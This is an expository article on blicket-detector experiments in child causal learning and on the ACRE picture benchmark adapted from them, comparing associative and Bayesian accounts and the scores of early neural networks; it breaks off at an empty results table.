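# Causal and Confounding Tests from Child Psychology as Evaluations of AI

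## How the tests work: hidden causes and ambiguous evidence

The blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", rest on it. Developmental psychologists use it to study how young children work out causes. A child watches a few demonstrations and then says which objects are blickets. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the device in *Detecting blickets* (2000), and since about 2021 AI researchers have adapted it into benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing computer systems. Some versions, such as *ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), show the demonstrations as pictures. Others describe them in writing to a language model, or let a program place the objects itself.

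The puzzles are small. For the basic ones, you can list every possible answer on half a sheet of paper, cross out those the demonstrations rule out, and compare the rest with the child's or program's answer.

### A session at the machine

*A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) describes a typical session with three- and four-year-olds. The experimenter shows the child a box and explains that it is a blicket machine and that blickets make it go. The experimenter puts object A on the box, and the box lights up. Object B is put on alone, and nothing happens. The experimenter then puts both objects on together twice, and the box lights up both times. The child is asked whether each object is a blicket.

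In the first session, A is a blicket and B isn't. But a child could reach that answer just by favouring the object with the better record, since the box lit up all three times A was on it and only two of the three times B was. So the researchers ran a second session with the same tallies, in which each object went on the box alone three times. A worked every time, while B failed once and then worked twice. Because B now set off the box without any help, the sensible answer is that both are blickets. A child who goes by the tallies would have to give the same answer in both sessions.

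A hidden helper operates the box, and according to Gopnik and colleagues neither children nor adults guess this. *Of Blickets, Butterflies, and Baby Dinosaurs* (Weisberg, Choi and Sobel, 2020) used a battery-powered box about 20 centimetres long with a pressure-sensitive plate on top, which a second experimenter controlled with a remote held out of sight. Because the experimenter can make any block a blicket, a block's appearance doesn't show whether it is one.

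The made-up word and the odd machine limit how much children can rely on what they already know, since no child has learned about blickets before the experiment. If an experimenter instead asks why a plant grew, a child can answer from her knowledge of plants, and the answer reveals little about how she learns. Weisberg and colleagues say that the method deliberately keeps the necessary prior knowledge small and under control.

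*Bayes and blickets*, by Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, compares a light switch with a headache pill. Seeing a lamp come on after one flick of a switch is enough to convince us that the switch works the lamp, because we expect switches to work every time and can think of little else that would have turned the lamp on at that moment. If a headache goes away after one pill, we are much less sure that the pill cured it. A child who draws a firm conclusion from four demonstrations is relying on an assumption she held before seeing them, that the detector is something like a switch.

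### Two meanings of confounding

In statistics a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them go together even if neither affects the other. Gopnik and colleagues give the example of someone who sleeps badly after drinking wine. Perhaps the wine is to blame. Or perhaps this person drinks wine mainly at parties, and the excitement of the party both accompanies the wine and spoils the night:

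- parties → wine → insomnia
- wine ← parties → insomnia

Under either arrangement all three go together, so the bare correlation between wine and insomnia can't decide between them. What differs is the pattern that remains after holding one factor fixed. If the wine is the cause, then among party nights alone the nights with wine will still be worse. If the party is the cause, wine makes no difference once we know whether there was a party. In symbols, the second arrangement implies

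Pr(wine, insomnia | party) = Pr(wine | party) × Pr(insomnia | party),

which says that on party nights drinking and sleeplessness are independent.

Child psychologists often call evidence confounded when two candidate causes always change together, even if no hidden factor is involved. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers. The child and the experimenter each pressed one lever at the same moment, on a count of three, and a toy duck and a straw puppet popped up in the middle of the box. They did this three times. Both levers were in plain view, but because they had never moved separately, either one might have raised the duck, the puppet or both, or the two might have interacted. Pressing each lever once by itself resolves the ambiguity.

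The blicket tests, and the machine versions built on them, mostly concern confounded evidence, because the experimenter puts several blocks on the box at once. The experimenter also chooses those blocks, so no outside factor both puts a block there and lights the lamp, as the party did when it both brought the wine and ruined the sleep. Exceptions include preliminary work that Gopnik and colleagues report on whether children can infer an unobserved common cause. A program with a perfect score on blicket puzzles has therefore shown that it can separate candidate causes that appear together, but it has not yet been tested on the epidemiologist's problem, in which a common cause like the party may be missing from the data.

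### Four inferences from three demonstrations

Suppose the machine follows a disjunctive (OR) rule, so it lights up if at least one blicket is on it and otherwise stays dark. There are four objects, P, Q, R and S, and three demonstrations.

1. P and Q together: the machine lights up.
2. Q alone: it stays dark.
3. P, R and S together: it lights up.

Each object either is a blicket or isn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments. The second demonstration removes the eight in which Q is a blicket. The first then removes the four remaining assignments in which P isn't, since something must have lit the machine and it wasn't Q. The third removes nothing, because P is enough to explain the result. Four assignments remain: P only; P and R; P and S; and P, R and S.

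| Object | Times on the machine | Times it lit up | Survivors in which the object is a blicket | What happens if it goes on alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 4 of 4 | on |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 0 of 4 | off |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 | undetermined |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 | undetermined |

Zhang and colleagues sort questions about these puzzles into four types. The simplest type relies on direct evidence, which comes from testing the object by itself. Q's failure in the second demonstration is direct evidence against Q.

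P has never been on the machine alone. We know only indirectly that it is a blicket, because P and Q lit the machine together and Q can't light it alone. Indirect evidence can also show that a group of objects will light the machine without showing which of them are blickets. If Q, R and S had lit the machine together, at least one of R and S would have to be a blicket. R and S together would then certainly light the machine, even though we wouldn't know the status of either object.

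Screening off also concerns Q, but in the first demonstration, where Q sat on a lit machine. The light shouldn't be attributed to Q, because P accounts for it. Direct evidence and screening off overlap here, since the trial of Q alone supports both. Zhang and colleagues separate them by reserving "direct" for objects whose solo trials agree with everything else seen of them, so they would classify a question about Q as screening off.

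The machine lit up the one time R was on it, but P was there too and would have lit it anyway. R is a blicket in two of the four surviving assignments, so the correct answer to "what happens if R goes on alone?" is that the evidence doesn't determine it. Someone who goes by covariation, that is, by how often a candidate cause and the effect occur together, gets this wrong. They answer "on" for both R and P, because the machine lit up every time either was on it (one out of one for R, two out of two for P). Someone who checks only whether an object has ever been on a lit machine gets Q wrong as well.

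The name for R's predicament is backward blocking, and it comes from the order of events in the child experiments. There the child first sees A and B light the machine together, and only afterwards sees A do it alone. On learning that A suffices, she should go back and revise her opinion of B downward. How far down? Griffiths and colleagues work this out with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Let ρ be the share of blickets among objects of this sort. After A and B light the machine together, the probability that B is a blicket is

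ρ / (1 − (1 − ρ)²),

and after A lights it alone, B's probability drops back to ρ. If half of all objects are blickets, B goes from 1/2 up to 2/3 and back to 1/2. If only one in six is, B climbs from about 0.17 to 0.55 and falls back to 0.17. B never becomes a non-blicket. It returns to where it was before anyone touched the machine.

For R the order is reversed, because the first two demonstrations had already settled P's status. An ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion in either order, and Zhang and colleagues use the name for any object in R's position. A more important difference between the two kinds of test is in how they handle answers. Experimenters usually ask children a yes-or-no question and look for a shift in how often the children say yes. A child who has seen many blickets and says "yes" to B has made a reasonable guess, but the picture benchmark offers "undetermined"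 as a third answer and marks the same guess as an error.

### Rules, and beliefs about rules

The reasoning so far assumed an OR machine. Under a conjunctive rule, or AND rule, the machine lights up only if all the required blickets are on it together. If the machine needs two blickets, Q's failure to light it alone doesn't show whether Q is a blicket, because no single object could have lit it. P and Q did light it together, so both must be blickets, even though the same two demonstrations ruled Q out under the OR rule.

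Weisberg and colleagues used a machine with a conjunctive element. A white block alone did nothing. White, black and orange together turned the machine red, and so did white, black and blue. All four blocks turned it green, with music. The experimenter then put up a screen, placed two unseen blocks on the machine, and announced that it had gone green. The two blocks had to be orange and blue, because the machine had never gone green with either of them missing.

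An overhypothesis is a belief about what kind of rule governs a machine, rather than about a particular block, so it carries over to untested objects. In *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, Goddu and Gopnik describe a task in which the evidence from one set of blocks suggests that A and C make music only in combination. With a new set of blocks, D alone does nothing, but D and F together activate the machine. Someone who expects an OR machine, which a single block can activate, will pick F as the cause, while someone who learned from the first set that the machine needs a combination will say it takes both D and F.

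A belief about the machine's reliability is of the same general sort. Suppose half of all objects are blickets and each blicket activates the machine only four times in five. After the first two demonstrations, Q still has roughly a 31 percent chance of being a blicket that happened to fail, compared with no chance if the machine were reliable.

### Watching, intervening and choosing a test

Intervening on a variable means setting its value rather than just observing it. *Causal Models and Cognitive Development* (Gopnik, 2021) illustrates the difference with nicotine-stained fingers. Yellow fingers are a fair predictor of lung cancer, but washing them will not prevent it, while quitting smoking will make it less likely. Goddu and Gopnik defend the view that a relation is causal when changing one thing would change the other.

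The detector can test whether a child understands that a block makes the music play or has only learned to use the word "blicket" for the block that goes with the music. In a version that Gopnik and colleagues report, the experimenter puts block B on the machine and nothing happens. The experimenter then takes B off and puts block A on, and the music starts. While it plays, the experimenter puts B back beside A and asks the child to make the music stop. The child has never seen the music stop because someone lifted a block, so she has to work out from what she has learned that she should remove A and leave B.

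A program that reads a written list of demonstrations gets evidence from interventions, because somebody placed the objects on purpose, but it neither made nor chose those interventions. Choosing interventions is a separate skill. Its basic principle is control of variables, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed. For example, the bad sleeper could try drinking alone at home and then going to a party sober.

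Some tests are also more informative than others. Information gain measures how much a result reduces uncertainty, in bits. In the earlier example of P, Q, R and S with the OR machine, four assignments remain possible. If they are equally likely, testing R alone gives exactly one bit, because the machine would light under two of them and stay dark under the other two. Testing R and S together gives about 0.81 bits on average, because the machine would light under three of the four. Testing R with P gives no information, because P lights the machine whether or not R is a blicket. If the machine instead needs any two blickets to light, R alone always leaves it dark, and testing R with P becomes useful. An experimenter therefore needs some idea of the rule to choose a good test.

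### What would a right answer show?

Suppose a program answers "on" for P, "off" for Q and "undetermined" for R. It may have worked through the possibilities much as above. Alternatively, its training data may have included thousands of puzzles with the same layout, from which it learned which answer goes with which position, or it may have included the psychologists' papers. These last two explanations are shortcuts, which are ways of getting a benchmark's answers right without the ability it was meant to measure. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it was meant to measure.

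The psychologists faced a version of this worry with children. Gopnik and colleagues concede that the first session, with A and B, fits the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an old formula from research on animal conditioning that strengthens or weakens the link between a cue and an outcome whenever the cue is present. Backward blocking was a better test because B is absent from the last demonstration, so the rule cannot weaken B's link to the outcome. But Griffiths and colleagues note that other researchers then built associative models that can weaken a link even when the cue is absent. Each harder puzzle ruled out one simple learner, but a different one could still solve it. With neural networks and language models, the simple learners are harder to list in advance, and some have no counterpart in a four-year-old. A machine could therefore get all of these puzzles right by doing something easier than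 reasoning about causes.

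## What the tests show about children

Children solve the simpler blicket puzzles before they start school. It is harder to establish how, because a child who only counts how often each object coincides with the light will give many of the same answers as a child who works out what causes it. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years redesigning the demonstrations to distinguish these two strategies, and AI researchers have since borrowed several of the designs.

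### The early experiments

*Detecting blickets* reported three studies with children aged two to four. The child first watched an object set off the machine, and the experimenter called that object a blicket. In one task, the child then saw which other objects set off the machine and said which of them were blickets. In another, the child learned which of the other objects were blickets and judged which would set off the machine.

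In 2001 Gopnik, Sobel, Schulz and Glymour gave two-, three- and four-year-olds evidence that was harder to interpret than in those tasks. They used pairs of sessions like the ones with A and B described earlier, in which an object succeeds the same number of times in both sessions but plays a different causal role in each. The children's answers matched the object's causal role. In *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status* (2017), Wente, Kimura and colleagues reported that the youngest children to have made such inferences were 24 months old.

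Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested backward blocking in three- and four-year-olds in 2004. The children saw A and B light the machine together twice, and then saw A light it alone. In the comparison condition, C and D lit the machine together twice, and then C failed to light it alone. B and D had identical records, since each was on the machine twice with another object and the machine lit up both times. Yet the children often said that B wasn't a blicket and that D was.

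The same researchers then varied how common blickets were. Children first watched the experimenter try twelve identical-looking objects from a box. For some children, two of the twelve were blickets, and for others, ten were. The experimenter then took two new objects, A and B, from the box for the backward blocking demonstrations. According to Griffiths and colleagues, children in both groups called A a blicket nearly 100 percent of the time. But four-year-olds were likely to call B a blicket if they had seen many blickets and unlikely to if they had seen few, although both groups had watched the same demonstrations with A and B.

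### Counting or inferring?

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, the old formula from animal conditioning, is the standard model of a learner who tracks associations. It gives each object a strength V, which represents how strongly the learner connects that object with the light. After a demonstration, the strength of each object on the machine changes by

ΔV = k(λ − ΣV),

where λ is 1 if the machine lit up and 0 if it stayed dark, ΣV is the combined strength of all the objects on the machine, and k is a learning rate. The bracket measures surprise. If the objects already predicted the light, almost nothing changes. For an object that isn't on the machine, ΔV is zero.

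Suppose k is 0.3 and every strength starts at zero. When A and B light the machine together, each gains 0.3. The second time, their strengths already add up to 0.6, so each gains only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and reaches 0.42. If A then lights the machine alone, its strength rises to about 0.59; if it fails to, its strength drops to about 0.29. B stays at 0.42 either way because it isn't on the machine. The rule therefore predicts the same answer about B and D, but the children gave different ones.

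The Bayesian account starts from the base rate r, the share of blickets among objects of this sort. After A and B light an OR machine together, the probability that B is a blicket is 1/(2 − r), which is the earlier formula simplified, with r in place of ρ. If A then lights the machine alone, the probability returns to r. If A alone fails to light it, B must have lit the machine, so B is certainly a blicket.

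The table gives numerical values for these predictions. The second row is for a modified associative rule, explained below. The first two rows show strengths and the last two show probabilities, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Account | B after A and B work together twice | B after A then works alone | B after A instead fails alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
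| Modified associative rule | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Bayes, r = 1/6 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Bayes, r = 5/6 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1 |

If two in twelve are blickets, r = 1/6 and B's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.17, which fits the four-year-olds' reluctance to call B a blicket. If ten in twelve are blickets, B's probability falls only from 0.86 to 0.83, which fits the other group's willingness to call B one.

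The match is loose, though, because a child's yes or no doesn't show whether she puts B's chances at 0.17 or at 0.35. Griffiths and colleagues also ran their own experiments with adults, whose numerical ratings agreed closely with the Bayesian figures. They claim only qualitative agreement for the children.

Defenders of association could explain backward blocking with a version of the rule that Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994) had already proposed. In this version, the associative strength of an absent object also changes, in the opposite direction to the strengths of the objects on the machine. With a learning rate of −0.1 for absent objects in the example above, B's strength falls to 0.36 when A works and rises to 0.46 when A fails. The children's answers shifted in the same directions.

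The modified rule still has trouble with the base rates, because A and B go through the same demonstrations whether blickets are rare or common. Starting new objects at a higher strength when blickets are common could fix this, but Griffiths and colleagues object that the learner would then need a way to work out the starting value. They add that a single strength can't distinguish a world where every object works 10 percent of the time from one where 10 percent of objects work every time. They also note that these children needed only three trials, while some experiments on association need dozens or hundreds, and that an associative model can fit both only by using a different learning rate for each. On the Bayesian account, the children learn quickly because they expect the machine to be reliable. Sobel (2011) argues more generally that the inferences children can make depend on how they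 represent their existing causal knowledge.

Comparing B to D is also a problem because the difference could arise entirely from children raising their opinion of D, by elimination, without lowering their opinion of B. McCormack and colleagues (2009) therefore used a different control, in which A and B light the machine together and then an unrelated object, C, lights it alone. A child who lowers their opinion of B should think less of B after seeing A work alone than after seeing C work alone. Five-year-olds did, but four-year-olds showed no difference. This weakens the evidence that four-year-olds do backward blocking, though it leaves their sensitivity to base rates unexplained.

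Benton, Kamper and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, used the same kind of control but gave children more to keep track of. Their detector was an animation on a screen. In the first experiment, 63 five- and six-year-olds saw A, B and C set it off together. Then, in the backward blocking trials, either A or an unrelated object D set it off alone. The children were less likely to call B and C blickets after A worked than to call the matching objects blickets after D worked, so they did revise downward. In the second experiment, with 64 children, the researchers put two objects on the machine in the last step instead of one. They found no sign of revision, even when A and B failed together, which on an OR machine proves that C is a blicket.

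Benton and colleagues propose that children are capable of both associative and Bayesian reasoning, and fall back on association when there is too much to hold in mind. Tracking associations requires one number per object, while tracking every combination of blickets and non-blickets requires four possibilities for two objects and sixteen for four. Age also seems to matter. They cite evidence that five-month-old infants respond associatively while eight-month-olds show backward blocking, and that adults facing three or four objects come closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the associative ones.

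The strongest evidence for counting comes from the control trials of the first experiment. D had lit the machine alone, so it had to be a blicket. A, B and C had lit it only as a group, and if half of all objects are blickets, each had a 4/7 (about 0.57) probability of being one. The children called all four objects blickets about equally often, as counting predicts, because each had been on a lit machine the same number of times.

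Benton and colleagues also fitted two models to the answers, a Bayesian one and a small neural network trained by a rule equivalent to Rescorla–Wagner. The network fit better overall, with a typical error of 0.15 against 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.13 against 0.16 in the second. Its whole advantage came from the control trials. On the trials where children had to revise an earlier belief, the two models tied at 0.19 in the first experiment, and the Bayesian model was slightly ahead in the second, at 0.14 against 0.16. The researchers acknowledge that they gave the children no information about base rates, although Bayesian models do best when children have it, and that testing on a screen may have made the answers noisier. The results are therefore good evidence that children sometimes count, but much weaker evidence that they only count.

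### When the machine needs two blickets

A conjunctive machine is a harder case for someone who goes by the tallies, because an object can fail every time it is alone and still be a blicket. In 2014 Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, tested whether children could learn such a rule and carry it over to new objects. The experimenter said that blickets had "blicketness" inside them, to make it plausible that one blicket might not supply enough. Children then saw one of two sets of training demonstrations:

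- OR training: A and C each worked alone and B didn't. Every pair worked.
- AND training: A, B and C each failed alone. A and C worked together, and the other two pairs failed.

Everyone then saw the same trials with three new objects. In the second, better controlled experiment, D failed to activate the machine alone three times, and E failed alone once. The machine then activated for D and F together, for D, E and F together, and for D and F again. On an OR machine, only F is a blicket. On an AND machine, D and F are both blickets, and E may or may not be one, because even a blicket would fail alone.

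The answer about D therefore shows which rule the person has learned. That second experiment included 74 children, mostly four and five years old, and 82 university students. Some participants received no training and saw only the new objects. Wente and colleagues later repeated the procedure in Lima with 90 children from relatively low-income families and 145 students, replacing "blicket" with the invented word "flipo". The table gives the share of each group who called D a blicket.

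| Group | After OR training | No training | After AND training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children | 32% | 42% | 92% |
| US adults | 11% | 8% | 25% |
| Peruvian children | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| Peruvian adults | 11% | 12% | 10% |

The children's answers depended on which training they got, but the adults' mostly didn't. When Lucas and colleagues asked which objects would make the machine go, 21 of the 25 children with AND training picked more than one, and none of the 25 with OR training did. Most of the adults with AND training, 18 of 28, picked a single object. This answers the objection that the adults had learned the rule but were stricter about what they called a "blicket".

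To check whether adults favor single causes only because they expect electrical gadgets to work that way, Lucas and colleagues gave 27 more students the AND evidence in a story about flowers that make a toy bear sneeze. None of them blamed the flower in D's position, which suggests that the preference isn't limited to gadgets. The preference also begins to develop before adulthood. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (2017), Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues found that children aged six to eleven were less likely than four-year-olds to infer the AND rule, and that adolescents and adults were less likely still.

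Lucas and colleagues gave D and E the same success rate, three times out of six for D and once out of two for E. After AND training, four-year-olds called D a blicket more often than E (92 percent against 68 percent). Counting only successes could explain this preference, since D had three and E had one, but it would produce the same preference after OR training, when the children treated D and E almost alike. Only the training differed between the two groups, so the children must have learned something from it about how the machine works.

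The adults' answers aren't foolish, either. In daily life one cause is usually enough, and someone sure of that can treat the solo failures of A and C as misfires. Lucas and colleagues expressed this in a model where the chance of the machine lighting up with n blickets on it is

P(light | n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b))).

Here g sets how reliable the machine is, and b sets roughly how many blickets it takes to activate it. A reliable machine needs one blicket if b is 0.2 and two if b is 1.2. The adults' answers fitted a learner who is nearly certain from the start that b is close to 0.2, while the children's fitted one whose average initial guess is 1.2 but who finds a wide range of values plausible.

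The researchers chose those starting beliefs to fit the answers, so the model shows only that a difference in prior belief could have produced the results. They also offer a rival explanation, that children search more freely among hypotheses and accept unlikely ones more readily, and they say their data can't separate the two. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, connects the freer search with evolution, arguing that a long, protected childhood gives children time to explore before they face the demands of adult life. Researchers disagree about whether young children do explore more widely. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) cites work in which random exploration declined between the ages of four and nine, and other work in which older children explored more broadly while younger ones kept repeating themselves.

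These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that children return to counting when the load is heavy. Wente and colleagues calculate that the AND task involves nine objects and 25 activation events, which is more than Benton and colleagues asked older children to handle. Either the amount of material is not the cause, or a clear training phase makes it much easier to handle.

The task is harder for some children than for others. Wente and colleagues also gave it to 96 children in Head Start, a US preschool programme for families below the poverty line. After OR training, these children called B a blicket about half the time, although it had failed on its own. Children from private preschools did so about 15 percent of the time. Many of the Head Start children came from homes where English wasn't the main language, so some of the gap may reflect how well they followed the instructions.

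### Noticing that evidence is confounded

In all of these experiments the experimenter chose the demonstrations. A scientist also has to notice when the evidence can't settle a question, and then find a test that will. Schulz and Bonawitz looked for the beginnings of this in play. They showed 64 preschoolers, with an average age of 57 months, the box with two levers, a duck and a straw puppet. For 16 children, the two levers only moved together. The other 48, in three conditions, also saw each lever move separately. The experimenter then put the box within reach beside a new one with a single lever, and left the child alone for a minute.

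Children normally prefer a new toy, but those who had only seen the levers move together played longer with the old box. Children who had seen the levers move separately played longer with the new toy in two of the three comparison conditions and divided their time about evenly in the third. Together, the comparison conditions matched the number of demonstrations, the number of times the toys popped up, and whether the child had worked a lever without the experimenter. These controls make it hard to explain the result by boredom or the fun of seeing two toys at once.

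Twelve of the 16 children with the confounded box also pressed each lever by itself at some point, which is the test that shows what each lever does. Between 31 and 50 percent of the children in the other conditions also pressed the levers separately, though they already knew what each one did and had spent less time with the box. Some of the separate pressing was therefore probably ordinary play rather than experimentation. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) found a lower rate in another study of play, where about half of the four- and five-year-olds isolated the objects when the evidence was confounded.

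Children's play can't show whether they are aware of what they don't know. In *Young children's metacognitive awareness of confounded evidence*, Köksal, Sodian and Legare (2021) asked 60 five- and six-year-olds directly. After two cubes lit a box together, the experimenter asked each child whether they knew if one particular cube could light the box or whether they needed to find out more. Fifty-three percent indicated that they didn't have enough information, compared with only 5 percent when the cube had lit the box by itself. Forty percent explained the difficulty at least once, for instance by saying that both cubes had been on the box, and 38 percent proposed trying the cube alone.

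Control of variables, the strategy for separating more factors, develops later. Chen and Klahr (1999) showed that children in the early school years can learn it from direct instruction, but children generally don't use it unprompted until about fourth grade, at age nine or ten.

An experiment published in 2022 tested 57 children, aged three to six, on both recognizing confounded evidence and looking for a controlled test. It used an OR machine and toy bricks glued together into sticks so that nobody could try one brick alone. To test recognition, the experimenter put a stick of four bricks on the machine, which lit up, and asked whether the child could know for sure which bricks were responsible. Children correctly said they couldn't know on 39 percent of trials, and on 22 percent of all trials they also gave a sensible reason.

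To test whether children would choose a controlled comparison, the experimenter showed that a stick made of bricks X and Y lit the machine, and said the goal was to find out about X. The child could try a stick that kept Y and replaced X, or a stick with two new bricks. Only the first stick helps, because if the machine stays dark, Y isn't a cause, so X must have lit it earlier. Children chose that stick 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. With three bricks and three sticks, they chose correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing, and the researchers could not clearly distinguish that result from chance.

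Children's ability to recognise confounded evidence was not significantly correlated with their ability to choose the controlled test. The correlation was −0.15 for the two-brick sticks and 0.20 for the three-brick sticks. Children who could explain why the evidence was inconclusive were also no better at choosing a test and explaining the choice. With only 57 children and two trials of each kind, the experiment could have missed a weak correlation, but it should have detected a strong one.

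Some children may also have chosen the correct stick, the controlled one, just because they like matching things. It shares a brick with the original, so it looks more like the original than the alternative does. Younger children did slightly better than older ones on the two-brick choice, which would be odd if the choice reflected an understanding of experiments, and the researchers suggest matching as a possible cause. Children both chose correctly and gave a relevant reason on only 30 percent of the two-brick trials. Those who did both on two-brick trials tended to do so on three-brick trials too, but choosing correctly on one type of trial did not predict choosing correctly on the other.

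The two abilities therefore need separate scores, in children and in AI systems. A benchmark of whether a system can tell if evidence settles a question doesn't measure whether the system could design a test to settle it, and choosing a good test is weak evidence that the system understood why a test was needed.

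## Neural networks trained on picture versions

ACRE, the picture benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2021, tests whether a program can tell what can be concluded from a set of demonstrations, and whether anything can. The program never chooses its own tests. None of the systems the researchers tried in 2021 reached 70 percent on any part of the benchmark. Two years later, a small network answered more than 98 percent of the harder questions correctly. Much of that improvement came from better recognition of the objects in the pictures, so the later scores need careful interpretation as evidence about reasoning.

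### How ACRE is built

The pictures are computer renderings of simple solids, such as cubes and cylinders, in various colours and materials. The solids sit on a large pink block that represents the blicket machine and glows when it is on. Each problem starts with six context images, which show different groups of objects and whether the block glowed. For each of the four query images that follow, the program has to classify the machine's state with those objects on it as "activated", "inactivated" or "undetermined". The blickets change from problem to problem, so learning that red cubes tend to light the machine in one problem doesn't help with the next. The machine always follows the OR rule and never misfires.

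ACRE has 30,000 problems with a total of 120,000 queries, divided equally into three splits. Each split has 24,000 queries for training a network, 8,000 for tuning its settings and 8,000 for the final test, according to *Does Visual Pretraining Help End-to-End Reasoning?* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2023). In the ordinary split, the test problems are like the training problems. In the compositional split, the test objects have combinations of shape, colour and material that never occur in training. For example, a network might train on blue cylinders and green cubes, then be tested on a blue cube. The systematic split changes how many of the six context images show a lit machine.

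In *Supplementary Material for ACRE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues reduce the four types of question to two objects, A and B. In the table below, the question is always what happens if B goes on alone.

| Type | Demonstrations | Machine lit when A was on it | Machine lit when B was on it | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A alone: lit. B alone: lit | 100% | 100% | activated |
| Indirect | A and B: lit. A alone: dark | 50% | 100% | activated |
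| Screening off | A alone: lit. B alone: dark. A and B: lit | 100% | 50% | inactivated |
| Backward blocking | A and B: lit. A alone: lit | 100% | 100% | undetermined |

B has a perfect record in three of the four rows, but the right answer is "activated" in only two of them. The actual queries can contain several objects, which makes them look harder than they are. Because the rule never changes, a short procedure answers all of them:

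1. Cross out every object that ever appears on a dark machine.
2. If this crosses out everything in the query, answer "inactivated".
3. If the query contains all the remaining objects from some lit context image, answer "activated".
4. Otherwise, answer "undetermined".

Step 3 works because some object lit the machine in that context image, and every object that could have done so is also in the query. Step 4 handles the backward-blocking queries. A network can get a perfect score if it learns this procedure, or an equivalent one, and can recognise the same object in two different images.

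### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tested ten systems, seven of which were neural networks that learned to answer directly from images. Random guessing gets a third of the queries right, and always giving the most common answer gets 37.3 percent on the ordinary split. The best of the seven networks, CNN-BERT, scored 43.6 percent. It used one network to summarise each image and a transformer to combine the summaries. Transformers, which are also used in today's language models, relate every item in their input to every other.

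The other three systems were hybrids in which an object detector turned each image into a list of objects and a separate module reasoned about the lists. The hybrid that reasoned with the Rescorla–Wagner rule scored 46.6 percent. The one that used the PC algorithm, which infers causal structure from patterns of statistical independence, scored 59.3 percent. The best hybrid, NS-Opt, searched for the causal structure that best fitted the demonstrations and scored 66.3 percent.

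Getting a whole problem right was much rarer than getting a single query right. CNN-BERT answered all four queries correctly in 3.5 percent of problems, about what you'd expect if it had an independent 43.6 percent chance on each query (0.436⁴ is 3.6 percent). NS-Opt did so in 27 percent.

The most informative comparison is with a baseline that uses only co-occurrence. It answered 88.9 percent of direct queries and 99.3 percent of indirect queries correctly, but only 7.2 percent of screening-off queries and 1.7 percent of backward-blocking queries. The last two scores are far below chance, so a learner that only counts co-occurrences gets nearly all the queries wrong in about half of the benchmark. Weighted by how common each query type is, the four scores average about 47 percent, which is similar to the Rescorla–Wagner hybrid's score and higher than the scores of all seven pure networks.

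The networks of 2021 had therefore not even learned to tally well. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, as far as these networks had any strategy, it was associative. Consistent with that conclusion, CNN-BERT scored exactly zero on screening off in the systematic split, where guessing would have scored a third.

On the compositional split, NS-Opt correctly answered 92.5 percent of direct queries, 76.1 percent of indirect queries and 88.3 percent of screening-off queries, but only 13.5 percent of backward-blocking queries. Backward blocking requires the model to report a tie between sets of causes, but NS-Opt searches for the single best-fitting structure, so it probably picks one of them.

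### Scoring well by answering "undetermined"

Backward-blocking queries make up 26.65 percent of the ordinary split, and "undetermined" is the right answer to the same share of its queries. The two shares are also equal in the compositional split (26.75 percent) and the systematic split (26.94 percent). Since the shares match and every backward-blocking query is undetermined by construction, no other query is undetermined. A program that always answers "undetermined" would therefore score 100 percent on backward blocking and about 27 percent overall.

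One of the 2021 networks, MXGNet, scored 59 percent on backward blocking, while its overall score was at chance. The 59 percent is not evidence of skill, because a program could match it without using the pictures. If the program answered "undetermined" 59 percent of the time and split its other answers evenly between "activated" and "inactivated", it would score 59 percent on backward blocking and about 31 percent overall.

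*Look, Remember and Reason* (Bhattacharyya, Panchal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in OpenFlamingo, a general-purpose model for images and text. On the systematic split, the model scored 38.6 percent overall, with 67.6 percent on backward blocking but 13.7 percent on screening off.

A slightly cleverer shortcut would do much better. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes a direct query as one where a context image already shows the same objects on the machine. A program could look for that image, copy its result, and answer "undetermined" if it finds no match. It would get all the direct and backward-blocking queries right. The published shares of those two types add up to 64 percent on the ordinary split, 67 percent on the compositional split and 68 percent on the systematic split.

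NS-Opt scored 66, 69 and 67 percent. It clearly didn't use this shortcut, because it failed on backward blocking, but an overall score in the sixties is not by itself evidence of causal inference. This shortcut can't produce scores above 90 percent. The matching program would fail every indirect query, so it couldn't score above about 88 percent even if it got all the screening-off queries right.

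### Comparing objects instead of images

Aloe, a network by Ding and colleagues, was the first to meet that standard. Their work dates from 2020, and its 2021 conference version included ACRE. Unlike CNN-BERT, which compared whole images, Aloe compares individual objects. It starts with MONet, a network that learns without labels to divide an image into objects, and represents each object as a short list of numbers. One transformer then processes the objects from all the images, so it can compare a cube in the query directly with a cube in the third context image. During training, the researchers also hid some of the objects and had the network predict them from the rest.

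Ding and colleagues barely adapted Aloe to blickets. They had also trained it on CATER, a set of videos in which the network has to say where a small golden object ends up after moving among other objects, sometimes hidden under a cone. For ACRE, they treated the six context images and one query image as a short video. They reused the MONet from CATER, kept the CATER settings apart from a smaller output layer, and published the scores from their first attempt.

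The table compares Aloe with NS-Opt and with LRR, the network from *Look, Remember and Reason*. All figures are percentages.

| System | Split | Direct | Indirect | Screening off | Backward blocking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
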